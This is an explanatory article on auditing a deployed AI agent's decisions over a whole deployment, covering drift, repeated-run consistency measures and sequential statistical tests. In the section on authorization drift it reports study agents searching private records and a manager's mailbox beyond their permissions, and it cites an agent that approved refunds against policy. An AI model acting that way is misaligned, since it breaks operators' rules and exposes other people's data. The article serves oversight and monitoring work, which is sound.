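# Auditing an AI agent's decisions across a whole deployment period

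## What an audit of a deployment period measures

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions through tools over many steps, together with the software, instructions and memory around it. While a chatbot might answer a question about refunds, an agent looks up the order, reads the company's policy, decides whether to refund the customer, and issues the payment. Companies now leave agents on the same job for weeks or months. Auditing a deployment period means examining the decisions an agent made over that whole time to find out whether it still decides as it did at the start. Managers of refineries and chemical plants have long faced a similar problem, because they need to know whether operators still follow the written procedures.

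The word "agent" has no settled meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares OpenAI's definition, a system that accomplishes tasks independently for a user, with that of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in which the model directs its own process and use of tools. An auditor mainly needs to know what counts as part of the agent. Everything around the model that shapes its behaviour is called the harness: the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before any customer writes), the settings, the tools and the handling of memory. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats a test of "an agent" as a test of the harness and model together, and in separate work on long coding sessions Anthropic found that the harness's design substantially affected results. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) also includes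 data and human oversight. On any of these views, an auditor who tracks only the model's version number will miss much of what determines the agent's behaviour.

An episode is one complete task, here one refund claim from the customer's first message to the decision. Ordinary benchmarks score episodes and report the average. The deployment period is the whole time that the agent is in use and someone audits its decisions. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) treat a system as deployed once it is in at least partial working operation, so a pilot with a tenth of the customers counts. They gathered practitioners' difficulties from three workshops and 87 papers. The unsolved ones include how to establish a baseline, which is the period or set of decisions an auditor compares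 later behaviour against, and how far behaviour may move from that baseline before somebody has to act.

### A refund agent that changes on day 61

In a hypothetical online shop, an agent decides 100 refund claims a day. It approves 20% of them for the first 60 days and 26% from day 61. Some claims are clearly valid under the shop's policy and many are clearly invalid, but 30 a day are borderline, such as a parcel posted back a day late or a jumper with a pulled thread that the customer may have caused. The policy does not settle these, so the grader (the program or person that scores each episode) accepts either decision.

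| Kind of claim | Claims a day | Approved a day, days 1–60 | Approved a day, from day 61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Invalid | 60 | 3 | 3 |
| Borderline | 30 | 9 | 15 |
| All claims | 100 | 20 | 26 |
| Decisions the grader accepts | | 95 | 95 |

On an average day the agent wrongly refuses two valid claims and wrongly approves three invalid ones, both before and after day 61. All 30 borderline decisions count as correct whether the agent approves or refuses the claim. Accuracy therefore stays at 95%, while the approval rate on borderline claims, such as those for a pulled thread, rises from 30% in the first month to 50% in the third.

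Grading each episode more carefully would not help, because no single episode contains the change. Anthropic illustrates its advice on testing with a refund task like this one. The graders check, among other things, that the agent verified the customer's identity, kept the refund to $100 or less, sent a confirmation and finished within ten turns. Each check uses only the record of one claim, so an approval on day 70 passes as easily as one on day 10. Anthropic recommends choosing tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict, since ambiguity adds noise to the scores. That is sensible for measuring ability, but it excludes borderline claims, where an agent has the most room to change. Anthropic also recommends rerunning tasks that an agent has mastered, to catch drift. Those tests would show the agent starting to refuse valid claims, but they would miss what happened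 on day 61.

There is good evidence that averages hide changes of this size in real models. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) put 900 benchmark questions to three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each. They counted a question as changed only if its pass rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and by more than chance would explain. The score on an instruction-following test rose by only 1.9 points from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, but the newer model did reliably better on 11.3% of the questions and reliably worse on 8.3%. When they randomly shuffled the version labels 1,000 times, the same procedure found no changed questions.

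Their results also include a case similar to the tolerant refund grader. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the instruction-following score fell by 3.9 points under strict scoring but by only 0.04 points under looser scoring that ignored surface formatting, so almost all of the drop came from formatting.

*Beyond the Mean* (2026) describes the same cancelling of gains and losses in small open models, where results changed reliably on 21% of questions after a minor update and on 28% after a change of generation. Asking each question only once missed 42% of these changes. Both studies compare model versions on benchmark questions, so their percentages may not hold for an agent that handles refunds, but gains and losses can also cancel out in an average over refund claims.

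### Chance, drift and case mix

Suppose the shop's auditor gives up on accuracy and watches approvals instead. A rise from 20 to 26 still has several possible explanations.

Some of the variation in an agent's decisions is random. A language model can respond differently to the same input, so an unchanged agent may approve a claim on Monday and refuse the identical claim on Tuesday. Suppose it receives the same 20 valid and 80 invalid claims every day, and has an 80% chance of approving each valid claim and a 5% chance of approving each invalid one. It will approve an average of 20 claims a day, with a standard deviation of about 2.6, and on about 95% of days the total will be between 15 and 25. In practice the claims also differ from day to day, which raises the standard deviation to about 4, so a single day with 26 approvals is little evidence that the agent has changed. But the average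 over 30 days has a standard deviation of only about 0.7, so a monthly average of 26 is far too high to be explained by chance.

Drift is a lasting change, gradual or sudden, in how an agent decides comparable cases. In the shop, the pulled-thread claim's chance of approval jumps from 30% to 50% and stays there. A rise of a third of a point a day over 60 days would also be drift. This definition doesn't imply that the agent has got worse, but some authors use the word more narrowly. *Agent Drift* (2026) uses it for a decline over long use and projects a 42% fall in task success, based on a simulation rather than on agents in service.

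Case mix is the make-up of the cases an agent receives, and it can change while the agent does not. Suppose a supplier ships a batch of faulty kettles. Valid claims rise from 10 to 18 a day, invalid claims fall from 60 to 52, and borderline claims stay at 30. The agent still approves 80% of valid claims, 5% of invalid claims and 30% of borderline claims. It therefore approves an average of 14.4 + 2.6 + 9 = 26 claims a day, the same total as under drift. Accuracy falls from 95% to 93.8% because valid claims are the kind this agent most often gets wrong. Accuracy, the usual score, is therefore not a reliable sign of whether the agent has changed, since it stayed the same under drift.

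The approval rate within each kind of claim distinguishes the two explanations. The rate for borderline claims rises to 50% under drift but stays at 30% with the faulty kettles. The comparison only works if somebody sorts the claims by the same rule throughout the period. If the agent sorts them, its sorting may drift too.

### What can change while the agent keeps its name

The shop may go on calling its system "the refund agent" through any of the following.

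- The model: a vendor may retire a version, or serve a newer one under a floating alias (a name that always points to the current version), which *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) lists as a source of extra movement.
- Default settings: a vendor may alter how much reasoning a model does when the customer specifies nothing, which is a reason to fix the level explicitly, as Xu and Wu did.
- The system prompt: a revision can repair some cases and break others while the score barely moves, a pattern that *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) tracks from one revision to the next.
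- Tools: in service, people migrate databases, change data formats and update tool libraries, as Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out.
- Stored memory: *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) includes a test case built so that a user's remembered dislike of having his work reviewed may pull the agent towards releasing software without review.
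- The length of the working context, meaning the text the model has in view: Anand (2026), in *Long-running AI agents quietly drop compliance rules*, imagines a data-checking job in which thousands of records have pushed the original rules out of view by day three.
- The users: customers learn which wording gets a refund, and a participant in the workshops of Rao and colleagues asked how to document the ways people change their behaviour through using these systems.
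- The outside world: *Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026) examines how answers change when the documents an agent searches change and the model does not.

Several of these changes happen without a decision by anyone at the shop. The agent's memory fills up and customers learn what works, while the company's list of changes stays empty. What customers learn also makes it harder to distinguish drift from a change in the mix of cases. If they discover that "arrived damaged" works better than "changed my mind", the agent receives different text about the same jumpers. Whether those cases are comparable depends on whether the auditor sorts claims by wording or by what happened to the jumper, and the auditor has to choose before anyone looks at the results.

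Pan and colleagues conclude from this that test results apply only to the exact configuration that produced them. After a change to a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow, the operator should document the change and retest whatever it affects. This works only for changes that somebody knows about, and the operator can catch the effects of other changes only by continuing to review the agent's decisions.

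### Four questions

An audit asks whether decisions changed, when they changed, why, and whether the change matters.

To tell whether the agent's behavior changed, the auditor needs a baseline and a rough estimate of how much the agent's decisions normally vary. In the shop, days 1 to 60 provide 6,000 decisions, which is plenty if the auditor has sorted them by kind.

The date is useful because it narrows the search for a cause and shows which claims to reopen. In Anand's scenario, an internal audit discovers the problem weeks later and traces it back to day 9, so every decision in between is suspect. Control charts, which plot a quantity over time with limits that trigger an investigation, can shorten such gaps. How often to check an agent depends on how fast its behavior drifts. *Reliability of AI Agents* models the uncertainty about one firm's deployed agent as a variance of P + qh, where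 P is the uncertainty left after the last evaluation, q is the rate of drift and h is the number of weeks since that evaluation. After about five weeks without a new evaluation, the uncertainty was as large as the biggest shift that accompanied any of the firm's own updates. The five-week estimate is loose, with a 95% interval of 1 to 21 weeks, and applies to that agent in that period.

To explain a change in the agent's behavior, the auditor needs a decision log: a time-stamped record of what the agent saw, did and decided, and of the version and settings it ran with. If the log shows an update to the shop's order-lookup tool on day 60, around when the behavior changed, the update is a possible cause, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. *Springdrift* (2026), which describes an agent that ran over 23 days, argues that people cannot trust a long-lived agent, however capable, unless they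 can reconstruct its decisions afterwards. A record of known changes also let the firm in *Reliability of AI Agents* separate out the effects of its own updates and estimate how much movement the record left unexplained.

Whether the change matters depends on the shop's aims, so statistics alone will not settle it. Sometimes the answer is easy. The news site Digital Today relays an account by Suja Viswesan, a vice president at IBM, of a customer-service agent that ignored the refund policy and approved refunds on its own. The invented shop is a harder case because all the new approvals are within its policy. At $50 a refund, six more a day cost about $9,000 over 30 days, which the owner may see as a waste of money. Or the owner may have wanted customers to get the benefit of the doubt all along, in which case the agent was too strict for its first 60 days and the drift is an improvement.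 A better decision can also look like a failure. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's booking policy and failed the test as written. Anthropic judged the result better for the customer, though the airline might not agree that it was the better decision.

An agent can be wrong for the whole deployment without drifting. Suppose the two valid claims that the shop's agent refuses each day always come from people who paid by gift card, and that it refuses every such claim on every run. Its decisions on those claims are consistent, but over a 180-day deployment 360 customers don't get money the shop owes them. Rabanser and colleagues point out more generally that an agent can be consistent and still pursue something other than what its user intended. Comparing later months with the first 60 days would not reveal the gift-card refusals, because the baseline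 contains them too. The auditor has to check the baseline against the refund policy before comparing later months with it.

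## How much an unchanged agent varies between repeated runs

The refund shop's records contain each claim only once, so they don't show the agent's consistency, meaning how often it decides the same case the same way under the same conditions. If it approves 9 of 30 borderline claims in a day, it may have a 30% chance of approving each one, or it may always approve those nine and refuse the other 21. To find out which, an auditor has to run the same claim through the agent many times, with the same model, instructions, tools and settings, and count how often the decision differs. A later difference is evidence of drift only if it is larger than this ordinary variation would produce.

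Every run has to start from the same state. If the agent issues a refund in the shop's real database during the first run, the order will already be refunded when the second run starts. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) avoided this problem by using ten simulated tools that always return the same output for the same input, so any difference between runs came from the model. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) used search tools that kept nothing from earlier runs.

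Much of the variation comes from the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each word. At a temperature of zero the model always chooses the most likely word, but runs can still differ. Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* that tiny rounding differences in the hardware's arithmetic can change which word the model chooses, and that one different step changes what the agent sees afterwards. Rabanser and colleagues add that the load on the provider's servers also affects this arithmetic.

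An auditor has to measure consistency with exactly the settings that the deployed agent uses, because a temperature setting may not take full effect on its own. Mehta ran Google's Gemini 3 Pro at a temperature of 0.7 and got identical sequences of actions in more than 99% of runs, because the service did not fully apply the temperature until he changed a second sampling setting. After that change, ten runs of a question produced 3.2 different sequences on average.

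### Measuring disagreement

Suppose ten runs of one pulled-thread claim give eight approvals and two refusals. The simplest measure is the share of runs that depart from the most common decision:

departure = 1 − (runs with the most common decision ÷ all runs) = 1 − 8/10 = 0.20

The Procedural Drift Project's *Evaluation approach*, a student research plan, calls this the decision disagreement rate. Another measure is pairwise disagreement, the chance that two different runs picked at random disagree. Ten runs make 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs. An approval comes with a refusal in 8 × 2 = 16 of them, and a refusal with an approval in another 16:

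pairwise disagreement = 32/90 ≈ 0.36

So two customers with this same claim would get different answers about a third of the time.

The order of the runs also matters, so the student plan includes a count of how often the decision switches from one run to the next. If the two refusals came in the last two runs, the decision would switch only once. A random order would put both refusals at the end only 1 time in 45, so the auditor might suspect that something changed during the test.

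Rabanser and colleagues measure whether an agent succeeds consistently. If p is the share of a task's runs that succeed, the task's outcome consistency is (2p − 1)². They average this over all tasks. It is 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when it succeeds half the time. Eight successes in ten give 0.36, which matches the pairwise figure only by coincidence, and here a higher number means more consistency. But the shop's grader accepts either decision on the pulled-thread claim, so all ten runs succeed and the outcome consistency is 1. For borderline claims, an auditor has to compare the decisions themselves.

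This measure is also too high on average when there are few runs. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run should score 0, but five runs cannot split evenly, and its average score is 0.20. The group's final paper also corrects a mistake in the outcome-consistency calculation that readers found in an earlier preprint, so anyone quoting this measure should use the final version.

Two runs can reach the same decision by different routes. Say one run looks up the order, reads the policy, checks the customer's past claims and issues the refund, while another skips the check. Yagubyan compares such sequences by counting the edits that turn one into the other:

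tool sequence similarity = 1 − (edits ÷ length of the longer sequence) = 1 − 1/4 = 0.75

The score for a task is the average over all pairs of runs. The divergence point is the first step where two runs differ, which is step 3 here.

Agents also fill in details, called arguments, each time they use a tool. Suppose two runs both refund $40 on order 12345 at the same step, but one gives the reason as "damaged" and the other as "faulty". They share two details out of four distinct ones:

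argument agreement = details in both calls ÷ distinct details in either call = 2/4 = 0.50

Yagubyan lines up the calls by step number, so a skipped step can lower this score too.

Abichandani and colleagues measure how far runs separate after they diverge. They compare two runs step by step, scoring 0 for equivalent actions, 1 for contradictory ones and 0.5 for unclear cases. They add up these scores as d₀ + γd₁ + γ²d₂ + …, where γ is below 1 so that later steps count less, and average the sums over pairs of runs. The sum is low if two runs differ over one email and then continue alike, and high if they never agree again.

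An auditor can learn little from ten runs of one claim, whichever measure they pick. If the agent approves eight times out of ten, its true chance of approving could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. In Section 1's shop, the approval rate on borderline claims rose from 30% to 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise on a single claim, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the auditor would need about 93 runs before the change and 93 after it. Spreading the runs over many borderline claims is more practical because the auditor can pool the results.

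### Results from three experiments

Three experiments from 2026 show how much agents vary in practice.

| Study | Tasks | Models | Runs of each task | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rabanser and colleagues | 165 general assistant tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks | 15 | 5 | 0 where adjustable |
| Yagubyan | 19 office tasks, such as scheduling a meeting | 6 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Mehta | 200 questions that require facts from several documents | 4 | 10 | 0.7 |

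The airline tasks are the closest to the refund shop. They come from τ-bench, a benchmark in which a simulated customer asks for refunds, cancellations and changes to bookings. Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of the original 50 tasks because other researchers had found errors in them. The assistant tasks come from GAIA, a benchmark that involves browsing the web and working with files. The models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, came out between March 2024 and May 2026.

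Over those two years accuracy rose steadily, but reliability improved much less. The group's overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness to small disturbances, and how well an agent's confidence predicts its success. The score rose moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA, and consistency was among the parts that improved least. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The group suggests that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs.

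In the study's public results, accuracy almost tripled between an older and a newer model, while outcome consistency rose only slightly. Princeton HAL's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists an accuracy of 20.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.761 for that small model from 2024. Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists 60.3% and 0.795 for an OpenAI model from December 2025.

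Even that small gain may come from one task. The paper describes five runs per task, but the published percentages fit three. A success rate of 60.3% matches 47 successes in 78 runs (three for each of the 26 tasks), but no whole number of successes in 130 runs (five for each). If there were three runs per task, GPT-5.2 had mixed results on six tasks and Claude 3 Haiku on seven. Princeton HAL's *Agent* page for the newer GPT-5.5 lists a broader consistency score, which also covers the route taken and the resources used. GPT-5.5 scores 0.84 on what appear to be the airline tasks, where GPT-5.2 scores 0.80, but GPT-5.5 scores only 0.61 on the other benchmark. An auditor therefore can't use the normal variation measured on one kind of work as the figure for another, even with the same model.

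Agents in this study chose similar kinds of action from run to run but varied more in the order they took them. Yagubyan found a related pattern across 1,140 runs, with tool sequence similarity averaging 0.87 and argument agreement 0.69. Fewer than 5% of the final messages matched word for word, so comparing the wording of an agent's replies would set off constant false alarms.

Runs varied much more when instructions were vague. On deliberately underspecified requests, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", argument agreement was 0.52, compared with 0.72 on clearer tasks, and sequence similarity was 0.79, compared with 0.89. There were only four vague tasks, but the result suggests that the refund agent varies most on borderline claims even when it isn't drifting. The shop's auditor should therefore estimate normal variation separately for each kind of claim.

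Yagubyan also reports that 60% of divergences began within the first two steps, and suggests monitoring just those steps. That advice has limited use because even the hard tasks took only three tool calls on average, and an agent that takes 50 steps to settle a dispute could diverge much later. In Mehta's experiment, repeated runs had produced different actions by step two for half of the questions put to Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, but for only 4–6% of those put to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

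### Whether inconsistency predicts error

Agents tend to be wrong more often when they act inconsistently. Mehta sorted questions by how many different sequences of actions an agent took over ten runs. The four models answered 82–87% of questions correctly when they took one or two different sequences, and 41–65% when they took four or more.

Part of this gap exists because hard questions cause both more variation between runs and more mistakes. After Mehta adjusted for difficulty, the correlation between the number of sequences and accuracy was still substantial for Gemini (−0.49), weak for GPT-5 and Llama (−0.16 each) and absent for Claude. Variation between repeated runs is therefore a useful warning of mistakes only for some models.

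Some kinds of inconsistency matter more than others. Yagubyan found that 90.2% of runs were correct in conditions with high tool sequence similarity, against 61.2% where similarity was low, while argument agreement had no clear relation to correctness. He concludes that varying arguments are harmless, which was often true in his tasks, as when one run searched for "Alice" and another for "alice". But the amount of a refund is also an argument, and refunding $400 instead of $40 is a serious error. Rabanser and colleagues found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation of the rules they checked on the airline tasks. The shop's auditor should compare the amount separately and ignore differences in phrasing.

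Mehta also tested how reliable a single run is. He picked one of the ten runs at random for each question and model, ranked the four models by accuracy, and repeated this 10,000 times. In 29.3% of cases, the ranking differed from the one based on all the runs. The gaps over all the runs were small, with Claude scoring 81.5%, GPT-5 79.6%, Llama 73.7% and Gemini 72.2%. Similarly, if an auditor tests an agent once in January and once in June, a two-point difference between the scores could easily be chance.

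A consistent agent can still make bad decisions. In Mehta's data, each model was consistently wrong on 5.5–10% of the questions, and these cases made up 61% of Claude's errors. Some were grading mistakes, such as rejecting "Pasek and Paul" because the answer key had "Pasek & Paul", but most of those he checked among the hard questions were real errors. Taking a majority vote over three runs raised accuracy by two points at most, because voting can't correct an early mistake that the agent makes in every run. Claude 3 Haiku is a more extreme case. Its outcome consistency was close to that of GPT-5.2, but if its airline results come from three runs per task, it failed at least 16 of the 26 tasks in all three.

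### "Drift" within a single task

Some researchers use "drift" to describe behavior within a single task. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, apply it to an agent that goes beyond its permissions while pursuing the user's goal, without anyone telling it to. In their example, a user asks an agent to draft a follow-up email. The contact record it already has is enough, but the agent also looks through private customer records and searches a manager's mailbox.

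Researchers built 648 tasks, each with a permitted way to finish the job and a tempting shortcut that breaks the rules, and tested 13 models in four rounds of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke the rules in 57% of runs, and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had the highest rate, at 61%. More capable models generally broke the rules more often. These rates don't estimate how often the models would break rules in ordinary use, because the researchers designed every task to include a temptation.

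Overstepping was also highly repeatable. Three models overstepped in more than half of all runs. On tasks where one of these models overstepped at least once, it did so in about 83–86% of runs. If Claude had been equally likely to overstep on every task, the figure would have been roughly 60%, so its overstepping is concentrated in particular tasks. Each model's overall rate was steady, with a standard deviation of less than two percentage points across the four rounds.

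An agent that searches the manager's mailbox in 86% of runs in both January and June has a serious problem, but it has not drifted over the deployment period. Cao and colleagues study drift from one step to the next within a session. They find, for example, that excessive data gathering tends to come in the first half of a task and expansion of the task's scope in the second half. Their experiment does not compare sessions months apart. If the rate of mailbox searches rose from 57% to 70% between January and June on the same tasks, that would be drift in both senses.

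### Variation over a longer period

Repeated runs measure an agent's variation at one moment. The comparison of models from 2024 to 2026 doesn't show how one agent changes over time either, because it compares different models. Rabanser and colleagues call for rerunning tests at regular intervals to see whether reliability lasts, which auditors can do by replaying archived cases. An agent that starts afresh on every run doesn't build up memory, but longer multi-step trials can show what happens as its memory fills up.

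A single afternoon of testing may underestimate normal variation. All the runs share that afternoon's server load, and if load affects the results, Monday's results may differ from Sunday's without any lasting change in the agent. Spreading the runs over two weeks would capture this variation, but it also gives the vendor more time to make an unannounced change. A decision log of the test runs makes it easier to distinguish normal variation from a vendor's change.

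The amount of variation can change. Abichandani and colleagues trained small Qwen models to behave more consistently and reduced the variation in their progress on tasks in seven of eight tests, by as much as half. A vendor's training could increase or reduce variation. Suppose the shop's agent approves 15 of 30 borderline claims every time and refuses the other 15 every time. After an update, it has a 50% chance of approving each one. Pairwise disagreement has risen from 0 to 0.50, which is drift, but an auditor could not detect it from the approval rate because the agent still approves 15 a day on average.

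## Sequential tests on a growing record of decisions

The refund shop's agent adds 100 decisions a day to its record, and a careful auditor will want to check it every week or even every day. Ordinary statistical tests don't account for these repeated checks. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the auditor runs it once, on a preset number of decisions. An auditor who runs it every week and acts on the first significant result has a new chance of a false alarm each week.

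Medical researchers met this problem in clinical trials, where results arrive patient by patient. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe published the original calculations in 1969. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives the chance of at least one false alarm when two treatments work equally well and researchers repeat a 5% test at equal intervals:

| Number of tests | Chance of at least one false alarm |
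|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

If the testing never stops, a false alarm is certain. Weekly checks over a 180-day deployment come to about 25 tests, so the auditor's actual risk of a false alarm is a little over 25%.

People often repeat tests in good faith. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists, 56% of whom admitted to checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data. One solution is to plan the checks and use a stricter threshold at each. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* reports that McPherson argued in 1974 that a trial's protocol should fix the number and timing of these checks. This works better for a trial with five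 planned analyses than for an agent, because the agent's deployment may have no fixed end and its managers look at the figures whenever a customer complains.

Recent work on language models shows how often standard statistical methods fail when they are reapplied after every new observation. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, ran a standard test on a moving window of scores after each observation, and it raised false alarms in 75% of streams where nothing had changed. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, recalculated an ordinary 95% confidence interval after each of 3,000 simulated episodes. The interval contained the true success rate at every check in only 53.5% of 200 streams. With a sequential method, this rose to 99.5%, but the intervals were wider.

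### Wald's test

A sequential test is one that an auditor can check after every new observation without raising its error rate. Abraham Wald described the best-known version, the sequential probability ratio test, in 1945, and factories used it for quality control during the Second World War. It compares two specific hypotheses by calculating how much more probable the record is under one than under the other.

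Suppose the shop requires its agent to verify a customer's identity before deciding a claim. The owner tolerates lapses in 2% of decisions but would want to know if the rate reached 5%. A reviewer reads 20 randomly chosen decisions a day and marks each one as a violation or as clean. A violation is 0.05/0.02 = 2.5 times as probable at the higher rate, and a clean decision is 0.95/0.98 ≈ 0.969 times as probable. The evidence starts at 1, and the auditor multiplies it by one of these numbers after each review:

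evidence = 2.5^(violations) × 0.969^(clean decisions)

| Violations in 100 reviewed decisions | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 5.1 |
| 6 | 13 |
| 7 | 34 |

Wald's test has two limits. If α is the permitted chance of a false alarm and β the permitted chance of missing a true rate of 5%, the auditor raises an alarm when the evidence reaches (1 − β)/α and clears the agent when the evidence falls to β/(1 − α). The reviewer keeps reading while the evidence is between these limits, which are 18 and about 0.105 when α = 5% and β = 10%.

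The lower limit is less useful for auditing a deployed agent, because an agent that behaves well in March could change in May. The auditor can drop the limit, keep watching, and raise an alarm at 20.

### Why an alarm at 20 is valid at any time

Ramdas and colleagues explain this kind of test as a bet. Imagine that the auditor starts with $1 and stakes all their money on each reviewed decision in turn. Every dollar becomes $2.50 if the decision is a violation and about 97 cents if it is clean. If the true violation rate is 2%, the average return on a dollar is

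0.02 × 2.50 + 0.98 × (0.95/0.98) = 0.05 + 0.95 = 1

so the auditor breaks even on average. At any rate below 2% they lose money on average. Turning $1 into $20 would therefore take a lot of luck unless the agent breaks the rule more than 2% of the time.

The auditor's money is an example of an e-process, a running measure of evidence against a hypothesis that rarely grows large if the hypothesis is true, whenever one looks. Formally, an e-process E is never negative, and if the hypothesis is true it satisfies

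average of E at τ ≤ 1

for every stopping rule τ. The rule can be anything that depends only on what the auditor has already seen: stop on Friday, stop after the third violation, or stop when the manager loses patience.

The limit of 20 follows from this inequality. Suppose the auditor stops as soon as they have $20. If that happened with a probability above 5% when the true rate was 2%, their average money on stopping would exceed 0.05 × $20 = $1, which the inequality rules out. In general,

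probability that E ever reaches 1/α ≤ α

The French mathematician Jean Ville proved this result, now called Ville's inequality, in 1939. Daily checks are safe because the word "ever" means the 5% covers all of them together.

The limit is slightly stricter than necessary. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) derives exactly how much stricter over a finite period. In the shop's test, the last violation before an alarm usually raises the evidence well above 20, so the actual chance of a false alarm is about 3.7% even if the reviews never end.

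E-processes also make it easy for an auditor who takes over in month three to continue from their predecessor's e-value. In *Hypothesis testing with e-values*, Ramdas and Wang (2024) point out that researchers can multiply e-values from successive studies, even if the first result prompted the second study. Ordinary p-values are hard to combine in this way, though Ramdas and Wang consider them a good choice when a study's design is rigid.

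### How long an alarm takes

Because the evidence multiplies, it is easier to work with logarithms, which add. A violation adds ln 2.5 = 0.916, a clean decision subtracts 0.0311, and the alarm is at ln 20 = 3.00. If the true violation rate is 5%:

average gain per decision = 0.05 × 0.916 − 0.95 × 0.0311 = 0.0163

decisions until the alarm ≈ 3.00/0.0163 ≈ 184

At 20 reviews a day, that is about nine days. The average is closer to 200 decisions after allowing for the overshoot past the threshold of 20. The wait also varies widely by chance. Four violations in a row would raise an alarm, but an unlucky auditor could wait for more than 400 decisions.

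At a true rate of 3%, the result is quite different:

average gain per decision = 0.03 × 0.916 − 0.97 × 0.0311 = −0.0027

When the agent breaks the rule in 3% of decisions, 1.5 times the rate the owner tolerates, the evidence still tends to shrink because 3% is below the break-even rate of about 3.3%. The alarm has only about an even chance of ever going off, and when it does, it takes more than 1,000 decisions on average.

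Wald's lower limit doesn't solve this. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* warns that his test may never end if the true value lies between the two hypotheses. If the decisions are independent, the test would eventually end, in this case after about 250 reviews on average. But it would clear the agent about 70% of the time.

A better remedy is to split the starting dollar, which Ramdas and colleagues call the method of mixtures. The auditor puts 50 cents on a rate of 5% and 50 cents on a rate of 3%, and adds up the winnings. The total is still an e-process, so the limit stays at 20, but each half has to grow 40-fold to reach it alone. If the true rate is 5%, the alarm goes off after about 227 decisions instead of 184. If it is 3%, the alarm will eventually go off, after roughly 1,700 decisions, or 83 days of reviews. Small excesses are slow to detect because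 a rate of 3% produces only one extra violation per 100 decisions.

The test is also slow to detect a violation rate that rises partway through the deployment. Suppose the agent violates the rule 2% of the time for 60 days and 5% of the time after that. By day 60 the auditor typically has about one two-millionth of their dollar left, so the alarm comes about 54 days after the change instead of nine. To avoid this, the auditor can divide the dollar into 180 equal parts and start betting a new one each day. The part that starts on day 61 has to grow 3,600-fold to raise the alarm, which takes about 25 days. CUSUM charts, which the next section covers, deal with the same problem by discarding old evidence in the agent's favour.

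### When the auditor chooses what to examine

An auditor who finds two lapses in claims for electrical goods will want to read more of those claims. Choosing claims this way invalidates an ordinary test, which assumes a sampling plan fixed in advance. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, worked out what the auditor can still conclude.

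The method tests the hypothesis that a system meets a required standard on every group of cases above a certain size. If the hypothesis is true, no choice of group gives the auditor a profitable bet, so the auditor can use earlier results to choose each new group. In the shop, the hypothesis would be that no sizeable group of claims has a violation rate above 2%. If the true rate for electrical goods is 20%, an auditor who concentrates on those claims needs about 19 reviews to raise an alarm, instead of 184.

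An audit that finds nothing is harder to draw conclusions from. To handle this case, the researchers test the opposite hypothesis, that the auditor's strategy will find a failing group within a set budget of cases. They prove that no valid test can reject this hypothesis before the budget runs out more often than its permitted error rate allows. An auditor therefore can't pass a system early because the first few cases look good.

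In a simulation based on difficult science questions, the researchers lowered a system's performance in chemistry. An auditor who already knew the weak group could detect the failure in 15–25 cases. An automated auditor that had to find the group itself took longer, but still did much better than fixed sampling plans. The fixed plans often passed the faulty system. Those passes were technically correct for those audits, but would mislead anyone who took them to mean the system was sound.

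The second experiment used software that extracts facts such as a patient's housing situation from clinical notes. The software agreed with human readers on 88% of 2,268 items, above the required 83%, but agreement in individual categories ranged from 58% to 100%. The adaptive auditor learned to sample the categories with low agreement more often.

This method finds failing groups but is poorly suited to measuring drift. The auditor seeks out bad cases, so the share of violations they find is an unreliable estimate of the rate across all decisions. If they find more in June than in January, they may just have become better at looking. The shop should keep its random sample of 20 decisions a day and do any targeted reading in addition.

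### Monitoring text for undefined changes

Counting violations requires a definition of a violation. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, instead look for changes that nobody has specified. Before each new item arrives, their program uses the earlier ones to identify what may have changed and bets on it. One version uses a language model to generate yes/no questions about the text. The program's winnings depend on how the new item's score compares with the average score of a calibration set, collected before monitoring began. In their tests, 30 calibration items were enough to keep false alarms under control.

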